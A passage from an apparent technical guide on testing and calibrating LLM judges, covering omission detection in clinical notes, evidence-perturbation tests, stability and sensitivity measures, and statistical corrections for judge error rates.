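Changing the instructions helped little. Fox and colleagues run a commercial judge whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", and it scored 0.518 on omissions. Deleting the line gave 0.505, and telling the judge to report omissions gave 0.556. With another prompt, letting a judge reason at length before answering raised the omission score from 0.570 to 0.670, but the scores on added and altered statements rose too, so the gap remained. A Gemini judge showed the same gap, scoring at least 0.95 on additions and alterations and at most 0.68 on omissions.

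This is probably because the judge can find a wrong dose in the note and compare it with the transcript, whereas a missing allergy leaves no text to find. If the judge had to support every finding with a quotation from the note, it could not report the missing allergy at all. RULERS has a milder form of this problem, because a reader can check a score of 2 by looking up the cited sentence but has to read the whole essay to check a score of 0.

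### Listing the facts before checking the note

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning the search for gaps into a series of lookups.

1. A model lists the medically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list.
2. A second step removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to leave them out. About 38 facts remain.
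3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The system flags the note if any fact with the grade "critical" is absent.

Each flag lists the missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript that establishes the fact. Anyone can check the flag by reading the quotation and searching the note. For example, a doctor who sees a flag about an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, can search the note for it in seconds.

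A comparison on 131 of the omission pairs separates the effect of the list from that of the lookups. An ordinary judge scored 0.570. It scored 0.634 when its prompt included the list of facts but it still gave only one overall score. A simpler version of the method, with a similar list and a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.786. The list therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement.

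Averaging the verdicts hides an omission, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission 92.9%. A cut-off on this average that flagged 2.1% of the complete notes caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% with the same share of false alarms. RULERS also averages its items, so in the five-item example a complete failure on one item lowers the score by only one point. If a rubric contains a requirement that every good answer must meet, the scoring formula needs a separate rule for it.

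On the full set, the rule flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check them in one call flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. It cost about $0.05 per note instead of $0.45. But its flag is a score below 10 with no fact attached, so the reader has to work out what was omitted.

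Both methods miss most omissions. When another part of the note mentioned the missing fact, the rule caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught 4. Some of those omissions may do little harm, since a doctor who reads the whole note can find the fact. The method with separate lookups is also worse than an ordinary judge at detecting invented statements, because an invention doesn't remove anything from the list. It needs a second judge that checks each statement in the note against the transcript.

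The researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, which might favour a judge that does the same. A cruder fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well on the same pairs (0.801), which makes it less likely that this overlap explains the result. A physician on the team, who didn't know which judge had produced which output, also agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all ten disputed notes they reviewed. No clinician from outside the team has reviewed the judges' output.

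Results on real notes were less clear. The rule flagged 51.7% of 87 notes with a known omission and 22.4% of 174 notes in which earlier reviewers had found no fault. Some of those 174 notes may contain omissions that the reviewers missed. In 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, the rule named the same missing fact as the reviewers, which is information that a score alone would not provide.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

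A judge can correctly flag an answer as faulty and still misidentify the fault. In their study of outdated citations, Shah and colleagues required the judge to choose a reason for each objection from a fixed list: replaced, not yet published, not applicable, content error, unsupported, or other. They counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason.

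The effect of this right-reason scoring depended on what the judge could see. When the judges had the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, the stricter rule removed one of Claude Opus 4.5's 38 catches and none of the other three judges' catches. In a pilot where Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it flagged all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for just 11. Counting only its flags would have hidden that it couldn't do the task properly without the documents.

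The drop was larger in a side study of Indian rules on rooftop solar power, even though the judges had both versions of each clause. Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 26 catches out of 42 (62%) to 13 (31%), and Gemma 4 26B from 32 (76%) to 9 (21%). Shah and colleagues draw no conclusions from these figures because the answer key failed their quality checks. People who checked a sample of 40 supposedly correct answers accepted only 23, so some of the "wrong" reasons may have pointed to real faults. The rule is also hard for people to apply. When an annotator scored 50 replies by hand, 35 scores matched the program's.

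A judge's reasons for objecting matter even when the answer is correct. In the main study, three of the four judges objected to between 19 and 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document. None of those objections was about whether the document was in force, so counting them as false alarms on that question would wrongly give these judges false-alarm rates of about 40% to 46%. The objections may still be mistakes, and they can be counted separately.

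A judge can also give the right reason only because it gives that reason for most answers. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations for the right reason. But it made the same kind of objection to 43 of 48 answers that correctly cited the same documents for a date before they were replaced. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of them a correct answer that passes, cut those false alarms to 5. Tests of reason codes therefore need matching cases where the citation is correct, or a judge that always writes "replaced" will appear able to identify outdated documents.

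### A checkable record for the dishwasher reply

The dishwasher reply gives the wrong end date because it follows the 2026 warranty terms instead of the 2024 ones. Suppose the 2024 terms also offer fixed-price repairs after the warranty ends, but the reply doesn't mention this. Before the judge sees the reply, a separate step lists the facts that a good reply to this customer needs, including the repair offer. The judge then fills in a record, giving the evidence before its answer.

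| Question | Evidence | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the end date right? | Order date; two-year clause in the 2024 terms; "March 2027" in the reply | No | Wrong terms applied |
| Does the reply mention fixed-price repairs? | Clause in the 2024 terms; no matching passage in the reply | No | Omitted |

A program can confirm that the quoted passages exist and that two years from March 2024 is March 2026. It can't rule out that the reply mentions the repairs in different words, so a person who doubts the second answer has to read the reply, which is short. The first answer needs the reason column because a judge that misread the purchase date as 2023 and applied the three-year terms from 2026 would also reject March 2027. Only the reason and the quoted order date would show that this judge's "no" was correct by luck.

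## Testing whether scores depend on the evidence

A judge can quote the 2024 warranty terms next to its "no" without having based that answer on them. A builder can test for this by changing the terms and asking again. The builder needs only items whose evidence or answers can be edited, not access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

### Four changes to make

| Change | What a measured score does | What an invented score does |
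|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence | Gives way to an abstention | Stays much the same |
| Make a small edit that changes the quality being scored | Moves in the right direction | Stays put or moves at random |
| Make an edit that leaves the quality unchanged | Stays put, apart from noise | Often stays put too, or follows length and style |
| Add a countable fault in known steps | Gets worse with each step | Stays flat or jumps to one end of the scale |

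For the dishwasher reply, the builder could remove the terms from the packet, change "two years" to "three years" in them, or renumber their clauses. For a judge that scores the accuracy of longer replies, the builder could plant one, two, four or eight wrong dates.

A tester can change the correct verdict by editing either the answer or the evidence. Editing the evidence is the stricter test because the answer stays the same word for word, so a judge that reads only the answer has no basis for changing its score.

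Because scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed, the builder should rerun unchanged items first and count only movement beyond that.

A test of whether scores depend on the evidence should change only the evidence. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) compares six ways of supplying patient records to a model. Its judge first checked the answers against the correct evidence and then judged them again without it. But the second prompt also changed the question, asking whether the answer was specific and direct. For five of the six methods, the two sets of verdicts agreed on 90% to 96% of answers, mainly because the judge failed nearly every answer both times. For the sixth, which had more passing answers, agreement was 65%. High agreement after the evidence is removed is therefore a poor indication of whether scores depend on it if almost every item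 gets the same score.

A builder can also replace the evidence with evidence from another item. Kumar and colleagues did this with the small model that matched a judge's complaints to the errors people had marked. The model accepted 67% to 96% of the real pairings. When they paired each complaint with an error from a different item, it accepted 0 of 298 pairings for news summaries and 3 of 300 for retrieval answers, so its decisions depended on the error it was shown.

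### Stability and sensitivity

A judge that ignores its evidence is perfectly steady when the evidence changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore describe a judge by two numbers. Let $J(x)$ be its verdict on an item, $x'$ the item after an edit that shouldn't matter, and $x''$ the item after an edit that should. Then

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x')], \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(x'')]$$

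$S$ measures stability and $R$ measures sensitivity. A judge that returns 87 for everything has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Both judges are useless, but averaging $S$ and $R$ gives each of them 0.5, so a report needs to give the two numbers separately.

Chen and colleagues measured both on a narrow question, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The edits that shouldn't matter changed the format, formality or order of clauses.

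Three people labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the edit. They agreed on 85% of labels on average, and the researchers kept only edits that most of them read as intended. The researchers had meant to pad some sentences without changing their claims, but phrases such as "as is well known" added new ones. In the first batch, the majority thought the claim had changed in 67% of the 46 padded or expanded sentences. A word filter cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about added detail, so the researchers left out both padding and expansion.

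Seven of the smaller commercial and open models then graded the sentences. A judge that changes its verdicts easily will have a high $R$ and a low $S$, so Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts themselves and set each judge's threshold to keep $S$ at 0.90 or above. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, which means the judges kept their verdicts after nearly all the irrelevant edits but also after two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them.

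| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Conditions deleted | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge deleted | Yes | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | No | 8.4% |
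| Formality changed | No | 5.3% |
| Format changed | No | 2.9% |

These verdicts depended on the evidence, since relevant edits changed them about six times as often as irrelevant ones, but the judges still missed most of the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an $R$ of 0.561, although agreement between its first and repeat grades was only 0.41. Llama 4 Scout missed about nine out of ten changes, with an $R$ of 0.093, but its agreement was 0.97. A builder who chose between the two by repeatability alone would therefore pick the less sensitive judge.

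The figures may understate what the judges detected, because a grade can move without crossing the threshold. They also cover only one kind of question and no flagship models. The abstract also says that telling a model to be accurate narrows its claims while making them more certain, but the study itself lists that experiment as not yet run.

### What surface features can reproduce

Developers usually validate a judge by how often it agrees with the labels on pairs of answers, but this may not reveal low sensitivity. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences. Given the same pairs as a judge, these predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% in RM-Bench, where chance is 50% throughout. Chen and colleagues report a range of 55% to 67% across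 five public sets, but it covers only four, because the fifth contains ratings instead of pairs.

In RewardBench, a judge that always chooses the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Its developers tried to keep judges from scoring higher by preferring long answers, and as a result judges can score higher by preferring short ones. RM-Bench handles this better because it presents every pair in three styles.

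Agreeing with 67% of MT-Bench votes therefore doesn't show that a judge reads the content. The comparison can also give evidence that a judge does read the content. GPT-4o's accuracy of about 88% on RewardBench, reported by Wang and colleagues, is far above what these surface features can explain. Publishing the surface-only figure beside the judge's would let readers make this comparison. The comparison can't settle what the labels themselves measure, since MT-Bench voters may simply have preferred answers of a certain length.

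### Agreement without the marking rules

Another common argument for trusting judges' scores is that several judges agree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* tested how much this agreement depends on the marking material. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded 15 Thai bar-exam answers with both the official grading regulation and the official answer, and then without one or the other. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

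| Graders and material | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Three models, all material | 0.77 |
| Three models, no grading regulation | 0.57 |
| Three models, no official answer | 0.47 |
| Three human examiners, all material | 0.36 |

Agreement fell each time material was withheld, so the models had been using it. But even without the official answer, the models agreed with each other more than the examiners did, although the examiners had it. Someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that the models' marks had a firmer basis than the examiners'.

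The models could have agreed for several other reasons. They still had the question and the candidate's answer, and the Thai civil code is public, so the law may have been in their training data and given them a real basis for some of the marks. They may also share biases, such as rewarding long or fluent answers. Three judges that scored essays purely by length would agree perfectly. The models' marks were also closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points per answer compared with 1.32 for the examiners.

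Another explanation is that the models interpret an unclear rule the same way. The regulation doesn't say how to mark a correct conclusion that omits the decisive provision. Two examiners were lenient about this and one was strict. In a larger panel of 26 models, 22 marked in or near the lenient range and none marked consistently in the strict range. Without the three answers that raised this problem, agreement was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three models, so the examiners' overall figure of 0.36 is mostly due to their disagreement over this rule.

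The study never removed the regulation and the official answer together, and 15 answers are too few for precise estimates. How far each grader's own marks moved is a better test of dependence than agreement alone, because graders can agree while all ignoring the material. Removing the official answer shifted one mark by 3.5 points out of 10, and removing the regulation raised GPT-5.4 Pro's average by 0.87. Those shifts are evidence that the marks depended on the material.

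### Answering questions about missing pictures

Models can often guess what missing evidence would have shown. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on questions from six image and video benchmarks without providing the pictures or mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They often described details of the absent picture as confidently as they would describe a real one.

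The percentages somewhat overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing is right half the time. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with options from A to E, random guessing would get about 20% right. GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 61.5% with them.

Much of the rest can come from the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading image models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

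Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and invited it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They suspect that a model told to guess uses only obvious clues, whereas one that proceeds as if it had the image also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. However, the result comes from one model, and the accuracy figures don't show why its performance fell. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that some answers come from patterns in the text and others from an internal representation of a picture that isn't there, but they have not tested this causally.

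Builders can test a judge more realistically by removing evidence without telling it. In use, a judge gets no warning when a file fails to upload, so a test that mentions the missing evidence may overstate how reliably the judge will handle such failures.

A blank is also an easier test than a plausible substitute. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave open models a black image, an image from another field, or a different image of the right kind. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of responses treated these as valid evidence. Training the models to decline cut this to between 3% and 18%. Black images stopped causing errors, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind. However, the models also began to decline some valid images, and the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model. Tests of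 the warranty judge should therefore also include the terms for a different appliance, as well as ordinary packets to check whether it has started refusing those.

### Judging answers about missing pictures

These experiments tested models that answer questions. A judge can more easily choose without the image, because it already has the answers and can compare how good they sound. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two answers about an image, with and without the image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice in 66.5% of cases with the image and 65.5% without it. On another, it agreed in 61.1% of cases with the image and 57.9% without it. No judge gained much more than 4 points from the image on either benchmark.

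Zou and colleagues trace this to a preference for informative answers. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name isn't visible in the photograph. One answer says so, and the other invents a name. The judge chooses the invented name, although the same model correctly replies that the name can't be determined when asked directly.

On the first benchmark, the better answer was the less informative one in only 32% of pairs, so this preference usually led to the right choice. Four of the judges were 41 to 60 percentage points less accurate on that 32% than on the rest. When the two kinds of pair were equally common, overall accuracy fell to about 55%. Performance rose by up to 9.8% when the judge first corrected both answers against the image and then compared the original answers with the corrected version. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may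 use images more.

A judge can be about as accurate with a picture as without one and still make different choices, since gains on some items can offset losses on others. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found this in a test of irrelevant evidence. Thirteen judges, instructed to ignore any picture, labelled how figuratively a phrase such as "kick the bucket" was meant in each of 200 sentences. Adding a picture that matched the meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Yet agreement with human labels was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with an opposite one.

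Adding a picture changed some of the judges' labels, but the changes didn't follow what the picture showed. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. An evidence test should therefore compare the two scores for each item and check the direction of each change. Comparing only averages would have missed that a fifth of the labels changed.

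### Faults that can be counted

When a program inserts the errors, the test's designer knows how the scores should change without asking a human rater. Jolley and a co-author describe such a test on the website of Arize, a company that sells evaluation software. They misspelled a known share of the words in a passage and asked GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral to score it from 0 to 10, where 3 meant that 30% of the words were misspelled and 10 meant that all of them were.

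GPT-4's median score was 10 for every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. It could tell a clean passage from a faulty one, but above that level its score didn't reflect how many words were misspelled. Claude sometimes gave scores between 1 and 4 when 80% of the words were misspelled. Mixtral, the smallest model, came closest to giving scores that rose in a straight line with the share of misspelled words. When the researchers planted sentences that expressed sadness, GPT-4 gave a 10 to every passage in which they made up more than 30% of the sentences. These are old models, and current ones may do much better, but the test is easy to repeat.

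A builder can take ten passages and make five versions of each, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the words misspelled. If the judge estimates the percentage of misspelled words, its scores should match those figures. If it rates spelling quality, its scores for each passage should get worse at each step, though not necessarily by equal amounts. Comparing versions of the same passage keeps differences in topic or style from hiding the pattern. If a judge can't detect changes in a fault this simple, there is little reason to trust its percentages for vaguer ones. For measuring spelling, a program that counts the errors is a better tool.

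A related control replaces the answer with text with no content, such as an opening phrase that isn't followed by a solution. The judge should mark none of these correct. If it rejects 50 out of 50 independently chosen examples, the true pass rate could still be as high as 6%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The examples should vary in form, since a judge may reject one kind of empty answer and accept another.

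### A test on 50 items

Suppose the builder of the warranty judge wants to know whether its verdicts on end dates depend on the terms. The judge can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to whether the date is right. The builder picks 50 replies on which its verdict matched a careful human check, 25 with the right date and 25 with a wrong one, and runs each of them three more times:

- without the terms, where the judge should answer "cannot tell"
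- with a different length of cover, chosen so that every right date becomes wrong and every wrong date becomes right
- with the clauses renumbered, which should leave the verdict unchanged

Before starting, the builder decides that the judge must respond correctly to at least 45 of the 50 items in each run. The 95% interval for 45 out of 50 is 79% to 96%, so a judge that just passes probably responds correctly about four times in five or better. A use with higher stakes would need a higher threshold or more items.

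| Run | Correct responses | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms removed | 22 of 50 | 31% to 58% | Fail |
| Length of cover changed | 31 of 50 | 48% to 74% | Fail |
| Clauses renumbered | 47 of 50 | 84% to 98% | Pass |

In Chen and colleagues' terms, $S$ is 0.94 and $R$ is 0.62. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the builder can use McNemar's exact test, which Kumar and colleagues also use for paired results. The first step is to sort the items by how the judge reacted to the two edits.

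| | Verdict changed after renumbering | Verdict unchanged after renumbering |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed after new length of cover | 2 | 29 |
| Verdict unchanged after new length of cover | 1 | 18 |

Only the 30 items on which the judge reacted to one edit and not the other count, and they split 29 to 1. If the judge were equally likely to react to either edit, each of these items would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

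$$\frac{2 \times (1 + 30)}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000006$$

The verdicts therefore depend on the terms, but the judge still fails because it missed 19 of the 50 changes. A judge that matched the average in the study of scientific claims would change about 16 verdicts after relevant edits and 3 after irrelevant ones. It would also pass McNemar's test (p < 0.005) while missing two-thirds of the relevant edits, so the builder needs the bar as well as the significance test.

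The errors also suggest a fix. The judge switched from "no" to "yes" in 20 of 25 cases, but from "yes" to "no" in only 11 of 25. Without the terms, it gave a verdict on 28 replies, and 23 of those verdicts were "yes". It apparently accepts a date unless something in the packet clearly contradicts it. The builder could require the judge to quote the clause that gives the length of cover and calculate the end date before giving its verdict, and to answer "cannot tell" if it finds no such clause. The revised judge needs to be tested on 50 new replies, because a prompt adjusted to the first 50 might work only on those.

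If the revised judge passes all three runs, the builder can say that its verdicts depend on the warranty terms. The builder still can't say how often the verdicts are right, because the builder chose only replies that the judge had already assessed correctly.

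## Calibrating scores against known answers and reporting them

To learn how often the warranty judge is right, the builder has to run it on a calibration set, which is a set of replies with known answers, chosen without regard to how the judge does on them. Suppose a person checks replies against the full records until the set has 100 with a wrong end date and 200 with a right one. The judge flags 80 of the 100 wrong dates, so its sensitivity, the share of faulty items it flags, is 0.80. It passes 190 of the 200 right dates, so its specificity, the share of sound items it passes, is 0.95.

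### Correcting a count for known errors

The builder now runs the judge on 2,000 new replies, and it flags 240 of them, or 12%. That isn't the share of wrong dates, because some flags are false alarms and some wrong dates have no flag. If $\theta$ is the true share of faulty items, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the judge should flag a share

$$q = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

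$$\theta = \frac{q - (1-c)}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.75} = 0.093$$

About 9.3% of the replies, or 187, have a wrong date. The judge caught about 149 of these and wrongly flagged 91 others, for a total of 240 flagged replies. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The estimate has three sources of random error: the sample of new replies and the two error rates, which come from small samples themselves. With $n$ new items, $n_1$ faulty calibration items and $n_0$ sound ones, the standard error is approximately

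$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 c(1-c)}{n_0}}$$

The standard error here is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 5.1% to 13.6%. A builder who treated the error rates as exact would report 7.4% to 11.2%, which is much too narrow. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the specificity, because most replies are sound and the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. If the true specificity were 0.90, the same 240 flags would imply a fault rate of only 2.9%. Extra checking time is therefore best used on right dates. With 800 right dates instead of 200, and the same specificity, the interval would shrink to between 6.5% and 12.1%.

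The formula can't correct for a judge that doesn't distinguish faulty items from sound ones. The denominator $s + c - 1$ is the gap between the judge's flag rates on the two groups, and the smaller it is, the more it magnifies every error. In Mohammadi's refund-desk study, one judge saw only the request and the reply. Its gap was zero on faults that left the reply unchanged, so the formula can't give an estimate for them. A negative estimate also signals a problem. If the warranty judge flagged 3% of the new replies, the result would be −2.7%, and the builder should suspect that the false-alarm rate of 5% doesn't apply to those replies.

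### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new items as on the calibration set. This assumption often fails for sensitivity, because some faults are easier to catch than others and the calibration set may contain a different mix of them than the new items do. The mix is especially likely to differ when real faults are scarce and the people building the set plant artificial ones.

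In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's own grader, which was not a language model, caught 91% of 416 faults planted in the records of clinical AI agents. But it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. A separate rule-based checker flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Correcting the grader's counts with the overall figure of 91% would not reveal these errors. Error rates should therefore be broken down by type of fault, and a fault that the judge never catches needs another detector. The checker alone caught 71% of the planted faults and a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, while the two together caught 97%.

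Published error rates also tend to be based on few items. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models for robots respond to risks, checked its judges against the consensus of two human experts. On one of its two tracks, GPT-5 wrongly passed three of the 51 responses that the experts had failed. That is an error rate of 5.9%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%.

### When faults are rare

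The experts in *EmbodiSafety* failed about half of the responses. A balanced set like this is an efficient way to measure both error rates, but it gives a misleading picture of how far to trust a flag. The share of flags that are right, called precision, depends on how common faults are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\theta}{s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)}$$

For the warranty judge, with the same error rates throughout, it falls steeply.

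| Share of replies with a wrong date | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 9.3% | 62% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The same goes for a judge's stated confidence. A builder can check it by grouping verdicts with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The stated confidence of Mohammadi's step-checking judge was off by only 0.033 on average, but he notes that this holds for the test set's proportion of faults. The judge also raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 100 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be right.

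Overall agreement with human labels can hide a judge's failure to detect faults. If 5% of items are faulty, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 95% of the time. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason. Cohen's kappa, one such measure, would be zero for that judge.

MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers and pupils, saw the effect of rare faults in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 evaluators, each a judge that looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a reply that breaks off. Analysts review flagged cases and may recommend changes to the product. Over six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. The team had a second model re-examine the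 flags, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The second model can err too, so this doesn't prove that the flags were wrong, but it meant that analysts couldn't rely on them.

The team made three changes, in different combinations for different evaluators:

- For most evaluators, the judge now reads a case up to five times, and the case reaches the main queue only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most cases still need about one call. Cases with split results go into a separate record.
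- Each evaluator has its own judge model. GPT-5.4 handles most of the structural and mathematical checks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of the judgements about tone and teaching.
- The rubrics reserve a fail for clear failures. Depending on the evaluator, the failure must be unambiguous, or must dominate the response, or the judge must consider the response as a whole and not fail it over a single item on a checklist. The old rubric for sycophancy, for instance, failed any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together, which caught warm replies that also corrected the student.

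On 2,482 artificial test cases, the old evaluators raised 4,002 flags, and 24 were right (0.6%). The new ones raised 88, and 43 were right (49%). The evaluator for shallow answers went from flagging more than half of the cases to flagging 0.12%.

The evaluators gave 21 × 2,482 = 52,122 verdicts, and only 45 were false alarms, a rate of about 0.09%. Half the flags are still wrong, because correct flags were just as rare.

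Requiring several failed runs also makes a judge miss more failures. If three runs of the warranty judge were independent and all three had to fail, its false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.0125%, but its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 51%. Repeated runs of one model share many of their errors, so in practice both would fall less. Rohlfs and colleagues guarded against missed failures with 570 artificial cases of severe failure, and the new evaluators caught all of them. But some evaluators had only 12 such cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%. The severe cases also don't show how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss.

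The rise from 0.6% to 49% is probably real, but its size is not exact. Fixed rules helped sort the old flags into right and wrong, while people checked all the new ones by hand. The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43 on the same cases, so either the old evaluators had missed real failures or the first check had rejected some. The team also reported results only on the cases it had used to choose its settings, and it did not test the three changes separately.

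### Adding a few human labels to many judge scores

The error-rate correction works for yes-or-no verdicts. For numerical scores, a builder can use prediction-powered inference, which estimates an average from many judge scores and corrects it with a small random sample of human scores.

Let $f(X)$ be the judge's score for an item and $Y$ the human score. With $N$ items that only the judge has scored and $n$ that both have scored, the estimate is

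$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the judge's average. The second is the judge's average error, measured on the items with both scores.

Suppose the warranty judge rates 5,200 replies for clarity from 1 to 10, and a person rates 200 of them picked at random. The judge's mean for the other 5,000 is 7.8. On the 200, the judge's mean is 7.7 and the person's is 6.9, so the judge scores 0.8 too high on average, and the corrected estimate of the mean is 7.8 − 0.8 = 7.0.

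The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and $\sigma_{Y-f}$ that of the differences between the two. If these are 1.5 and 1.4, the standard error is 0.10 and the 95% interval runs from 6.8 to 7.2. The judge's scores alone would have given 7.8 with a margin of only 0.04, which is precise and wrong. The person's scores alone, with a standard deviation of 2.0, would have given 6.9 with a margin of 0.28. The judge has narrowed that margin to 0.20, as if the person had rated about 390 replies instead of 200.

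This method also handles invented scores. If a judge gives every reply an 8, the method adds 8 in the first term and subtracts it in the second. This leaves the human average with its own margin of error, so the judge does no harm but saves no labelling. A judge whose scores vary at random makes the margin of error wider than it would be with the human scores alone. To prevent this, a builder can multiply the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how closely they follow the human scores.

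For the estimate to be valid, the 200 replies must be a random sample of the ones in the report, and the judge must use the same model and prompt for all of them. Nobody can have adjusted the prompt to fit those 200. The replies should also be independent, since the builder learns less from ten replies in one conversation than from ten in different ones. The result estimates the average score this person would have given, so if the person is too strict, the estimate will be too low.

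The first assumption is the easiest to violate. Suppose half the replies are long, and the judge overrates long replies by 1.3 points and short ones by 0.3. If a person in a hurry rates only short replies, the correction is 0.3 instead of 0.8, and the estimate is 7.5 instead of 7.0. The interval would be about as narrow as before, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

An uneven sample is fine if the builder chose it deliberately and knows the proportions. For the end dates, a person could check 100 replies drawn at random from the flagged ones and 100 from the rest. Suppose 62 of the flagged replies and 2 of the others have wrong dates. The raw share, 64 out of 200 or 32%, is far too high because flagged replies make up half the sample but only 12% of all replies. Weighting each group by its share of all replies gives 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 9.2%, close to the earlier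 estimate.

A random sample must come from the batch the builder is reporting on, so each new batch needs fresh labels. The error-rate correction can reuse an old calibration set even when faults become more or less common, provided the judge still catches the same share of them. If the builder can label some items from every batch, random sampling is safer because it measures the judge's errors on that batch.

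### Asking the judge a different question

Calibration can also show that a judge is answering the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies explanations that language models write when a rule system turns down a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The model's explanation mentions only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused again.

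Arunkumar wrote seven sets of rules as programs, so he could compute whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. The questions included whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts the explanation named would get the request approved.

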